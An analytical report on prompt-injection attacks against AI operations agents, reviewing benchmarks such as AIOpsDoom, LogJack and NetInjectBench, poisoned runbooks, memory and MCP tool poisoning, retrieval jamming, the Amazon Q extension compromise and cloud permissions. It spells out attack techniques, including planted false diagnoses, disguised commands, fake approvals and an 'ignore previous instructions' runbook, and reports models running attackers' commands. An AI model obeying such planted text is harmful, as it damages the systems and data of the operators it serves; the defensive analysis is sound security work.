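| | GPT-4.1 | 90 | 84% |
| Attacker's goal | Downgrade | 60 | 93% |
| | Package repository | 60 | 88% |
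| | Configuration | 60 | 88% |

The application and the model made the largest differences. Pasquini and colleagues also suggest that downgrades worked best because they look most like a normal repair, but the difference between 93% and 88% is only three runs out of 60, which could easily be chance. The gap between the two frameworks is about as small. Flash's supervision apparently did little to protect it even with the better model, GPT-4.1, since the agent still adopted the planted fix in 82.2% of trials.

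The researchers conclude that more advanced models are safer, because GPT-4.1 more often noticed that the tainted entries were malformed and contained information that didn't belong. Two models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule. The difference between 96% and 84% would also matter little to an attacker who can repeat the attack.

### Why some runs failed

Pasquini and colleagues sorted the failed attacks by cause. Either the tainted text never reached the agent, the agent ignored some or all of it, or the agent recognised an attack. In four of the five AstronomyShop failures, the text never reached the agent, which is consistent with the large volume of data in that application that an attacker cannot taint. In HotelReservation, the most common cause, accounting for 6 of 13 failures, was that the agent received the text garbled by URL encoding and did not follow it. In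 the other seven, either the text did not reach the agent or the agent detected the attack.

The 13 failures do not match the published success rate. HotelReservation had 60 trials, so 13 failures would mean 78%, while the reported 82% implies 11. The rates by framework, by model and by goal all imply 18 failures in total, but the failure analysis lists 20. The paper does not explain the two extra failures, which would lower the overall success rate only from 90% to 89%. *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, a later summary for security managers by Koetzle and Pasquini, gives 89.2%, which no whole number of successes in 180 trials would produce.

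It therefore matters why each attack failed. An agent that never opened the tainted entry escaped by chance and might open it next time. Across all three applications, only a handful of attacks failed because the agent understood what it was reading. The reported success rate thus combines the chance that the planted text reaches the agent with the chance that the agent accepts it, and the second is higher than the published figures.

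The attack on the scheduled agent succeeded in 11 of 15 runs (73%), with four successes in five runs on SocialNet, four in five on AstronomyShop and three in five on HotelReservation. The rate for the same agent and model with an alert was 82.2%. With only 15 runs, the true rate for the scheduled agent could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%, so the results don't show whether an alert makes the attack easier. The paper is also inconsistent about the attacker's goal in these runs, which is a downgrade in the text but the malicious repository in the table of results.

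### LogJack

AIOpsDoom tests whether an outsider can carry out the whole attack, from planting text to deceiving the agent. Shah's LogJack benchmark skips the delivery and tests how different models respond to the attacker's text. Most AIOpsDoom texts recommend a change and leave the agent to work out the steps, whereas a LogJack text contains the exact command the attacker wants the agent to run.

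Shah wrote 42 test cases and stored them as real AWS resources. They cover application logs, error reports, build output, audit events and the logs of small on-demand programs. Thirty-two contain an attack, with goals such as widening permissions, copying data out of the account and running the attacker's code. The other ten are harmless controls, some of which describe a resolved incident and include the repair commands that engineers had already run. Shah labelled the attacks obvious, disguised or obfuscated. An obvious attack contains text claiming to override the system. A disguised attack closely resembles a planted diagnosis because it looks like an incident note, with an error, a made-up procedure number and a command that supposedly resolves the problem.

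Each model had three tools for reading the resources and two for running commands, which intercepted and recorded every command without executing it. Shah tested eight models on April 9 and 10, 2026, under three sets of instructions. The active version said the agent could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The passive version added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes. The encouraged version told it to execute a fix directly once it had identified one. Each model ran through every case five times under each version, so the 32 attacks produced 160 trials per model and version.

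Shah's main measure is the share of trials in which the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. A broader measure counts any dangerous command, whether or not the attacker wrote it.

| Model | Planted command verbatim, active | Planted command verbatim, passive | Any dangerous command, active | Trials where the model flagged an injection, active | Any dangerous command on harmless cases, active |
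|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 0 of 160 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 10 of 160 | 2% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 15 of 160 | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next (Alibaba) | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 14 of 160 | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B (Mistral) | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 16 of 160 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 34 of 160 | 0% |
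| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 128 of 160 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 115 of 160 | 0% |

The models differ far more in their resistance than the two in AIOpsDoom did, and general ability does not explain how they rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the planted command in more than half its trials, while Kimi K2.5 did so in about an eighth. Anthropic's larger model, Opus, did worse than its smaller one, Sonnet. Operators therefore cannot assume that the more capable or expensive model in a family resists these attacks better.

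Six of the attacks tried to make the agent run the attacker's code, which usually gives the attacker full control of the machine. Llama and Gemini each issued such a command in 29 of 30 active trials, GPT-4o did so in 22, and the two Claude models never did under any instructions.

GPT-4o resisted an obvious attack in all five trials but followed a disguised one, with an invented procedure number, in all five. Devstral ran one planted permission change in all five trials, giving the reason "The resolution is documented in the logs". Engineers do write resolutions into incident notes, so relying on them is sensible in most workplaces, but it becomes a weakness when strangers can write in the same place.

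### The effect of "do not execute fixes"

The passive instruction reduced verbatim execution to zero or nearly zero for every model except Llama, which still issued the planted command in 30.0% of trials. It also ended dangerous commands on the harmless cases, where Llama's rate fell from 44% to zero. One added sentence prevented most of the harm that Shah measured, without new software. But an agent that follows this instruction no longer repairs anything, so it helps teams that want a diagnosis, not those that bought the product to fix incidents overnight. Even teams that only want a diagnosis may still be at risk, because the passive trials did not measure whether the report still recommended the attacker's command to the engineer, who might then run it by hand.

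When the instructions told the agent to execute fixes directly, attacks that run the attacker's code succeeded more often against GPT-4o, rising from 22 to 28 of 30 trials, but less often against Llama, falling from 29 to 19. Shah does not explain the drop. A model's response to a change of wording is hard to predict, so a team that edits its agent's instructions has to test again.

### Detecting an attack and acting on it anyway

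Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged an injection in 71.9% of the active trials and never issued a planted command. It still issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the active trials, usually as a step in an investigation or repair it had devised itself. It issued no dangerous commands on the harmless cases, which suggests that the attacker's text changed its behaviour even though it refused the planted command. A false error report can lead an agent to repair something that isn't broken, and the agent may choose a drastic repair.

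Claude Opus 4.6 issued a dangerous command in 15.6% of the attack trials and in 18% of the harmless ones. About half of the commands in the attack trials matched the planted text and so certainly came from the attacker. But Opus's overall rate was no higher with an attack than without one, so some of its "dangerous" commands were just its normal way of working. Llama's 44% rate on harmless cases also suggests that agents can issue dangerous commands without an attacker. Llama treated commands it found in a log as instructions, including in reports of incidents that were already over.

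In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address the command would have sent data to. It then ran the rest of the attacker's proposed repair, which changed a live configuration value. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". An attacker who knew about this behaviour could include an obviously malicious component as a decoy and put the real change in the part the model would keep.

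Shah counted a command as "dangerous" if it matched any of a list of text patterns, such as changes to permissions or a download piped straight into a shell, and did not check the patterns against human judgement. The verbatim measure is more reliable, because only the planted text would lead a model to write the attacker's exact command. It probably undercounts, since it misses planted commands that a model rewrote in its own style.

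### One chance in eleven, ten times over

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, so a low success rate per attempt may still be a high risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Claude Opus 4.6 issued the planted command in 8.8% of active trials. At that rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.912¹⁰). Shah's 95% confidence interval for the single-attempt rate is 4.9% to 14.2%, which would put the ten-attempt figure between 39% and 78%.

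The attempts are probably not independent, though. Shah's examples suggest that a text tends to work on a given model either every time or never, as the two texts did with GPT-4o. If three of the 32 attacks always worked on Opus and the rest never did, the success rate would be about 9%, close to the one observed. An attacker who picked one text at random and sent it ten times would then have about a 9% chance of success, because the repeats add nothing. An attacker who sent ten different texts from the set would have about a 69% chance, which is higher than the formula predicts. Such clustering would also make Shah's confidence intervals too narrow, since they are calculated as if the 160 trials were independent, when there were only 32 texts.

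Results for the same model in a different setting show how inaccurate the formula can be. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Evidently, attempts almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded early in others. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so the agent's environment made more difference than the number of attempts.

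It is also unclear what counts as one attempt against an operations agent. Ten tainted entries that the agent reads in a single query are closer to one attempt than to ten, because the model processes them together and the repetition may make it more likely to reject them. A new attempt requires a new investigation. An attacker who can trigger alerts can start one, but each investigation leaves records that a defender might notice.

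### What the two experiments leave out

No command in LogJack took effect. A real cloud account might have refused some of them for lack of permission, and the agent might then have given up, asked for help or tried another way. Shah's harness ended each trial at the first dangerous command, so the trials could not show what would have happened next. In AIOpsDoom, the judge compared remediations with the attacker's goal. This measures what the agent proposed or did, not whether the attacker could then break in.

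Both test agents had a general command line or something close to it. Commercial products often have more limited access, and both the AWS and the Azure agent refuse some operations. Such limits would probably stop many of LogJack's attacks, such as those that widen permissions, and Shah describes the results as an upper bound on the impact where an agent's tools are more constrained. The limits are less likely to stop a downgrade or a changed health check, because operations agents are meant to make such changes. Neither experiment included a commercial operations agent, so neither provides attack success rates for the products companies use.

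Pasquini and colleagues also assumed a defender who did not know about the attack. An operator who did know could at least tell the agent to distrust repair advice in user-supplied fields, but the experiments do not measure how much that would help.

Finally, the tested models are old. AIOpsDoom used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. LogJack's newest models date from early 2026, and several were already behind the frontier when Shah tested them. The 90% and 86.2% figures come from agents using those models, and developers have worked hard on prompt injection since.

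### Prompt injection on the models of late 2026

Anthropic reports results for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, on a benchmark run by Gray Swan, which organises public contests to break AI models. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and using graphical interfaces. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from those contests that had worked across several models. Against Fable 5.1, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. In the tool-use scenarios, which most resemble an agent that queries a log store, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

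Many of these attacks were tailored to other models, and Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Scores also change with the collection. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, the testing conditions had changed, and Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model.

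OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement. The share of indirect injection attacks that its model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts the attacker's success rate from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so the test resembled its training. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score too well for them to be informative.

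These results make it likely that current models would do better than GPT-4o on both experiments, especially against orders and obviously hostile commands. They are weaker evidence about the planted diagnosis. Gray Swan's attacks aim at irreversible harm, such as stealing data, destroying it or moving money, and a model can learn to be wary of those actions whatever reason the text gives. But engineers routinely ask agents to return a service to an earlier version. To refuse a harmful rollback, the agent has to find out that the reason given for it is false, so the attack tests its ability to diagnose faults as well as its resistance to planted instructions.

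Longer and more realistic tasks also produce higher rates. In November 2026, PromptArmor, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, published *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that hides them in extended office work such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.4% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 7.6%, Claude Fable 5.2 in 10.0% and xAI's Grok 4.5 in 91.4%. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to find high rates, but it used the same benchmark for every model, and the results differed widely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded GPT-6 Astra, failed in 33.3% of cases, so an operations product that still runs on it would be deceived more than four times as often on this test as one that has moved to Astra.

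## Attacks through runbooks, tickets, memory and connected tools

Besides telemetry, an operations agent investigating a slow checkout may read runbooks, past incident reports, the ticket that started the investigation, and notes it saved earlier. It may also call tools that other companies run. Attackers can put a false diagnosis in any of these sources, and a wiki page lets them write far more text than a user name in an error message does.

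Bilal and colleagues class tickets, chat transcripts and outside documents as untrusted, and internal runbooks and incident reports as semi-trusted, because the latter are valuable but may be out of date or altered. They point out that AIOpsDoom tests telemetry attacks directly on operations agents, while much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents. Two experiments from 2026 use operational settings, one with a runbook and one mostly with tickets, chat messages and alerts, but both are small.

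| Channel | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbooks | Staff who can edit the wiki or repository, and anyone whose tickets the system indexes | When it looks for guidance on a symptom | One small test on a diagnosis system, where the attack failed |
| Past incident reports | Engineers and the agent itself | Sometimes before its first query | Attacks on general-purpose agents |
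| Tickets and chat | Customers, contractors, staff | At the start of an investigation and during it | One benchmark with small models and simulated tools |
| Stored memory | The agent, from whatever it has read | At the start of a session, or when it searches | Attacks on general-purpose agents |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | When it connects to the tool | Attacks on general-purpose agents |
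| Tool results | The supplier, and often outsiders | After every call | Demonstrations on coding agents |

### Altered runbooks

A company's runbooks rarely all fit into a model's prompt, so in retrieval-augmented generation, software searches them for the few that best match the alert and gives the model only those. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker adds or edits a document so that the search selects it and its content changes the model's answer.

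An attacker who can edit the lamp shop's wiki might change the page on slow checkouts to say that the first step is always to roll the database back to an older release. Developers usually defend against injection by training models to treat what they read as data, not instructions. That rule is hard to apply to runbooks, which are instructions the company wants the agent to follow. To spot the fake step, the agent would have to know who last edited the page or work out that a downgrade makes no sense.

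Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriFleetRCA*, tested a poisoned runbook on a live Kubernetes cluster. Their system runs on one in-house graphics card, for operators who cannot send logs to a hosted model. It collects logs and cluster state, picks the 25 most relevant lines, adds the runbooks, and asks Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, for a cause and a runbook step. The researchers caused four faults, such as a release that pointed to a missing software image, and ran each one five times in each of five configurations, for 100 analyses.

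The poisoned runbook contained text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and delete the namespace, the section of the cluster that held the application. In 80 analyses, a simple filter rejected the file before it reached the model. The researchers switched the filter off for the other 20, and the model never recommended the deletion. It identified the correct cause in 17 of those 20, compared with 18 of 20 in the same configuration with the filter on.

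The runbook attack failed in all 20 trials, but this is weak evidence that a more plausible runbook would also fail. All 20 trials used the same text, and zero successes in 20 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 16%. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the text was "loudly worded". They expect that a quieter one, such as a claim that teams normally recreate the namespace, would pass their filter, but they did not test whether the model would follow it. When Pasquini and colleagues planted text in logs, orders to ignore instructions never worked, while a plausible false diagnosis worked in 90% of trials.

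### False entries in the incident history

Some agents also search reports of earlier incidents. The agent in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) fetches the most similar past reports before its first tool call. Each report records what the agent did and is labelled resolved, regressed or inconclusive. Every new incident adds a report to the collection.

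An attacker who deceives such an agent once may therefore influence later incidents too. Suppose the lamp shop's agent downgrades the database and the attacker then stops the broken requests, so the repair seems to have worked. The agent files a report that the downgrade resolved the incident, and the search returns that report the next time errors rise. In the test system, separate software inspects the cluster to decide whether a repair worked, but a production agent may have only the error rate, which the attacker controls.

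Odmark and colleagues measured how much true past reports help an agent, but did not test an attack. They scored the agent from 0 to 1 on detection, diagnosis, repair and avoiding new damage. Past reports raised the score by a statistically significant 0.058 in one of three scenarios. Across all three the gain was 0.039, which was not significant with a sample of 60. A false report might do more harm than these small gains suggest, because the researchers found that reports about the same underlying mechanism mattered more than the number of reports, and an attacker can write about exactly the fault they plan to cause.

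The closest tested attack, MemoryGraft, targeted general-purpose agents. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises it, researchers planted false records of successful tasks, which the agents later retrieved and imitated on related tasks.

Agents without a history are immune to this. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes current SRE agents as starting each incident with no memory of earlier ones, but some products now keep a history. In Microsoft's example, Azure SRE Agent used a stored incident from January when it proposed a restart. AWS's guide to its agent has a chapter on "learned skills".

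### Documents that make the agent refuse

Retrieval jamming uses the same search to stop the model from answering. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that adding a single "blocker" document can be enough. They attacked question-answering systems that searched 2.6 million Wikipedia documents or 8.8 million web pages, using 100 sampled questions for each collection. Their attacker could add and edit only one document.

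The first part of the blocker copies the question, which makes the document a close match. The search placed it among its top five results more than 97% of the time. The second part is 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) that look like nonsense but push the model towards refusing. The attacker finds them by trying replacements for one token at a time, asking the system the question again, and keeping whichever version brings the answer closest to a refusal, such as a statement that the documents lack the information.

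Blockers prevented answers to between 28% and 73% of the questions that the systems had answered before, depending on the model, the collection and the kind of refusal. The six models were small, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A blocker made for one of them rarely worked on another, succeeding at most 19% of the time. The researchers also built blockers directly against larger commercial models from 2024, using ten questions for each. These blockers prevented answers to three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

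This method would be hard to use against an operations agent. It took 160 rounds on average, with up to 33 questions per round, so building one blocker can take about 5,000 questions, and outsiders normally can't question a company's internal agent. The attacker must also know how the agent will word its search, which is more realistic because alerts tend to use standard texts. Shafran and colleagues also tried a blocker that is easier to build, which tells the model to ignore everything else and refuse. It jammed up to 90% of questions on the older models, but current models resist such instructions much better.

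Bilal and colleagues list jamming as a threat to operations agents, because a refusal during an outage delays the repair. They propose measuring how long an agent under attack takes to reach its first useful action. Nobody has published such a measurement, so the evidence on jamming comes entirely from tests on question-answering systems. Unlike those systems, an operations agent can query telemetry directly, so a jammed runbook search might only slow it down.

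### Tickets and chat messages

Outsiders can reach tickets more easily than runbooks, since any customer with a support account can file a ticket. Sending chat messages usually requires an account inside the company, but many teams let customers or contractors into shared channels.

The most direct test is *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 130 scenarios for agents that run computer networks. In each scenario, the model receives a task from an operator and one piece of operational text, such as a ticket note, chat message, alert or runbook excerpt, and then chooses one of six simulated tools. Four do fairly harmless things, such as fetching logs or opening a ticket. Of the other two, one reads the map of the internal network and the other applies a configuration change.

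Eighty scenarios contain an attack. Half of the attacks are blunt orders to ignore policy or skip approval. The other half claim authority, for example by saying that a manager has already approved the change or that an emergency update has replaced the normal runbook. Shayoni and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if the model applied an unapproved change or read the network map when it should not have. They ran the attacks on three small open models, first with no safeguards and then with a warning in the prompt that the operational text was untrusted and that high-impact changes needed a verified approval.

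| Model | Unsafe actions, no safeguards | Unsafe actions, warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3% | 63.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 58.8% | 3.8% |
| All three | 82.5% | 25.6% |

Without safeguards, the blunt orders worked in 67.5% of trials and the claims of authority in 97.5%. With the warning, the rates fell to 13.5% and 37.8%. The model had access to the ticket but not the company's approval record, so it could not look up whether a claimed approval was real, as a human engineer would.

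The warning did almost nothing to stop the models from complying with requests for the network map. They complied in 11 of the 12 trials with the warning, though this is a small sample. The warning may have failed because it required approval before high-impact changes, and reading a map changes nothing. Teams that write such warnings tend to think first about damage to production, but an attacker may want the map to plan the next step.

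These rates are probably much too high for the products of late 2026. The models have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, and each made a single decision with no chance to investigate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* analyses a public competition in which attackers who impersonated an administrator or the user succeeded in 3.4% of about 111,000 attempts. But a sudden claim of authority looks odd in an ordinary email, while statements that a change has approval are routine in operations tickets. The benchmark is more useful for showing that false approvals work better than blunt orders than for estimating how often either would work on a current agent.

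### Memory and attacks spread over several sessions

Agents with persistent memory save notes in one session and use them in later ones, so an attacker can plant a false note while the user is doing something harmless. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a two-phase attack of this kind. First, a user asks the agent a question about a document, image or PDF that the attacker has published. The file contains a hidden rule that the agent may mistake for the user's preference and save. Later, when the user asks for an ordinary task, the agent retrieves and follows the rule.

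An engineer at the lamp shop might ask the agent to summarise a supplier's notice. The notice contains a hidden statement that this team always turns off the firewall's rate limits during an outage. The agent saves this as a rule and, weeks later, turns the limits off during an incident. Whoever reviews the incident will find no trace of the notice in that day's telemetry, and deleting the notice does not delete the saved rule.

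The attack succeeds only if several things happen in turn. *MemSecBench* (2026) requires that the agent saves the false content, recalls it in a later session, lets it influence its work, and produces the harmful result. The overall rate is the product of the rates at each step:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(recalled, if saved) × P(acted on, if recalled)

The high rates in this literature often describe just one of these steps. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises an attack called Sleeper Memory Poisoning, in which one model saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time. When agents recalled the memory, they took the attacker's action in 60% to 89% of trials. If an agent recalled it in half of its later sessions, it would take the attacker's action in 30% to 44% of all later sessions. The measured overall rates varied a lot with the model and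 the software that manages its memory.

The design of that software greatly affects how vulnerable an agent is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two general-purpose agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes copies its saved memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent decides to search it. Hermes was much more vulnerable to every type of attack tested. In both agents, false entries influenced later sessions without any further action by the attacker. None of these studies used an operations agent. The same mechanism would apply to any product that keeps memory between incidents, though the rates might differ.

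An attacker can also split a harmful task over many sessions so that no single request looks wrong. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark of such attacks with seven agent roles. One role is a DevOps agent that may handle deployments and incidents within its runbooks but may not touch production without approval. In one example, separate sessions carry out plausible operations tasks: auditing a system, reading a database's structure, opening a configuration file, summarising it, and sending the summary to an outside address.

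Azarafrooz tested detectors, not the agents themselves. Whether a model judged each session separately or read the complete log of all sessions at once, it caught about half as many attacks when the evidence was spread across sessions as it did on an easier set. The test used 54 scenarios per set and models from one company, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Tool descriptions, tool results and compromised servers

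Agents that connect to tools through MCP ask each server for the name, description and input format of each of its tools. The model reads the descriptions as ordinary text to decide which tool to use, so a supplier can hide instructions in them that take effect before the agent calls any tool. The supplier can also change a description after the customer has approved the tool, or give a tool the same name as a trusted one.

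*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reviews the research on these attacks. In one demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, the description of a fact-of-the-day tool led an agent to leak a user's entire WhatsApp history through a different tool. Similarly, the description of a status-page tool could change how an operations agent uses its Kubernetes tool. The largest test in the review is MCPTox, which has 1,312 malicious cases built on 45 real servers with 353 tools. Against OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, 72.8% of the attacks succeeded. Acharya and Gupta attribute this to the model's skill at following instructions, which would mean that better models are not automatically safer. That result is old, and developers have since trained models against injection.

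An attacker can make a tool return hostile results without the supplier's cooperation. When Tenet Security sent false error reports to Sentry, Sentry's own server delivered them to coding agents as genuine data. Operations agents get most of their telemetry through tools like this, so text that an attacker injects into logs reaches them as a tool result.

The least studied case is a trusted server that an attacker has taken over. None of the three MCP benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta compare covers it. Such a server could return false metrics as well as false text, and the agent would have no reason to doubt them. The potential damage is growing, because the share of MCP tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Agent software also has ordinary security flaws. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) cites a study that found 19 code-execution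 flaws in 11 agent frameworks.

AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) discloses similar flaws in two of the company's AI coding products. In Kiro, planted instructions could lead to code execution without the user's confirmation, through the file that lists the product's MCP servers. The fix asks for confirmation only in supervised mode. In Amazon Q Developer, an injected suggestion could leak data through network lookups with `ping` or `dig`, which engineers use to test connections. An operations agent needs these commands too, and a list of "read-only" commands would probably include them.

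A later flaw affected the software behind Amazon Q's code editor plugins. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically once the user had agreed to trust the project. SC Media reports that this could expose active cloud credentials, and that AWS released a patch on May 12, 2026, about three weeks after learning of the flaw. All of these products run on developers' machines, so their flaws show how such tools fail but are not evidence of flaws in the vendors' operations agents.

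### Skills from public marketplaces

AWS's guide to its operations agent also has a section on migrating runbooks to skills. A skill is generally a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows with whatever access it already has. A company can write its own skills or copy them from a public marketplace.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Half showed evidence that they could run shell commands, and 13% that they could reach credentials. Developers can list the tools a skill uses, but the list removes confirmation prompts for those tools and doesn't restrict the others. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. An automated scanner rated about one in twenty skills suspicious or malicious, but the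 researchers had not finished checking its verdicts by hand. The sample left out the most popular skills, so it is a poor guide to what a typical company installs. Still, a team that copies a skill for restarting services is using a runbook written by a stranger, and it may include code.

### The Amazon Q Developer compromise

In July 2025, an attacker got instructions for an AI agent into the Amazon Q Developer extension that Amazon distributed. The extension adds an AI assistant to the code editor Visual Studio Code and had nearly a million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*.

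AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains how the attack happened. The extension's build system held a GitHub access token with broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public GitHub repository. TechRadar dates this to July 13. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

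The malicious code in the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code ran whenever a user started the extension. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* states that the code tried to call Amazon Q's command-line agent. The attacker's prompt was meant to make that agent delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025). The attacker didn't need to write deletion code for particular systems, because the agent would have worked out the steps and used the developer's access.

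A syntax error made the call fail, and AWS found that the code had not changed any services or customer environments. AWS revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It published its bulletin on July 23, ten days after the malicious change.

The incident is strong evidence that an attacker can deliver a prompt through a trusted vendor's update. The prompt never reached the agent, so it is unknown whether the agent would have obeyed it. Filtering logs, tickets or runbooks would not have helped, since the prompt arrived inside the agent's own software.

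## The agent's permissions, credentials and control channel

The prompt that an attacker hid in Amazon Q Developer would have run with the access of whichever developer started the extension. Similarly, the harm that text planted in a log or runbook can do depends on the permissions of the agent that reads it. Cloud platforms grant those permissions through mechanisms that predate language models. The services that carry an agent's messages and commands can also have flaws, and an attacker who exploits one may not need to deceive the model.

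### Identities, roles and tokens

A cloud platform treats an operations agent like any other program. An administrator gives it an identity, which is an account for software, and attaches roles. Each role allows certain operations, such as reading logs or restarting a server, on certain resources. With each request, the agent sends a token, a piece of signed data that proves which identity is calling and normally expires after a while. The platform checks the token and the roles, then allows or refuses the operation. As with Hardy's compiler, the platform does not check the reason for the request.

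In Kubernetes these identities are service accounts, and the permission system is role-based access control (RBAC). An administrator can apply the same role, which is a list of permissions, to one namespace or to the whole cluster, depending on the type of binding that connects it to the account. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends granting permissions in a single namespace wherever possible.

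On AWS, an agent takes on a role in each account where it works. AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* describes a central agent that does this across many accounts. The agent has read-only access to Kubernetes clusters, and the customer can restrict that access to certain namespaces. Because customers share the service, one might try to make an agent use another customer's role. AWS guards against this form of the confused deputy problem with a condition on the role that allows only agents from the role owner's account.

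Azure SRE Agent receives its identity when a customer creates it. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, even a Reader-level agent gets the Monitoring Contributor role across the customer's entire subscription, which contains all the resource groups. This role lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings. A Reader-level agent can't restart a service by itself, but an explanation planted by an attacker might lead it to close the alert that would have revealed an intrusion. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

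An agent also holds credentials for services outside the cloud platform. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure SRE Agent sends email and Teams messages using an employee's sign-in, accesses GitHub through another sign-in, and can use API keys for MCP servers. If the customer removes the agent's cloud roles, the GitHub sign-in and API keys still work.

### Acting on a person's behalf

When Azure SRE Agent lacks a permission, an administrator can let it use theirs. Microsoft says this access ends with the operation, except in a deep investigation. There, Azure stores the administrator's token, encrypted, with the approval record, and the agent reuses it for every operation until the investigation ends. If the agent reads a tainted log entry later in the investigation, it still has the administrator's rights when it decides how to respond.

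People can also use the agent to exceed their own permissions. In *How to Connect Azure SRE Agent to Azure MCP*, a guide on Microsoft's community site, dbandaru (2026) warns that anyone with access to an agent connected to Azure MCP effectively inherits the permissions of the agent's identity. For example, a junior engineer who can't open the payment service's settings could ask the agent for them.

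Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes four levels of access to Azure's agent. Readers can view its conversations, Standard Users can chat and request changes, Authors can write response plans, and only Administrators can approve changes. However, a Standard User can also upload documents to the agent's knowledge base, and so could plant a false runbook. An Author can't approve a restart, but response plans in Autonomous mode don't need approval, so an Author can apparently write one that has a Privileged agent restart services.

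Microsoft avoids most of these problems in a smaller version of the agent, which it previewed in November 2026 in the Azure Container Apps portal. That version uses the user's identity, asks permission before it reads anything, and can't change resources. A person also has to start each session, so it can't respond to an alarm when no one is available.

### Why incident repair invites broad roles

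The usual advice is to follow least privilege, giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. This suits a program that does the same thing every day, but an operations agent has to find a fault that nobody has located yet. In a microservice application, the fault is often in a different service from the symptom. If the lamp shop gives its agent write access only to checkout, the agent can't repair the payment service that is making checkout slow.

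A team discovers a missing permission in the middle of an outage, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until somebody abuses it. A team that sees a repair fail for lack of a permission will therefore be tempted to grant it permanently. Doing so would not have helped in Takayama's test, because the agent was kept from restoring the firewall rule by AWS's own list of supported operations, which customers cannot extend.

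Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources* recommends starting at the Reader level and moving to Privileged "after you trust the agent's behavior". A few months of good repairs are evidence that an agent can diagnose accidental faults, but they are poor evidence of how it will handle faults planted by an attacker, which it may never have encountered.

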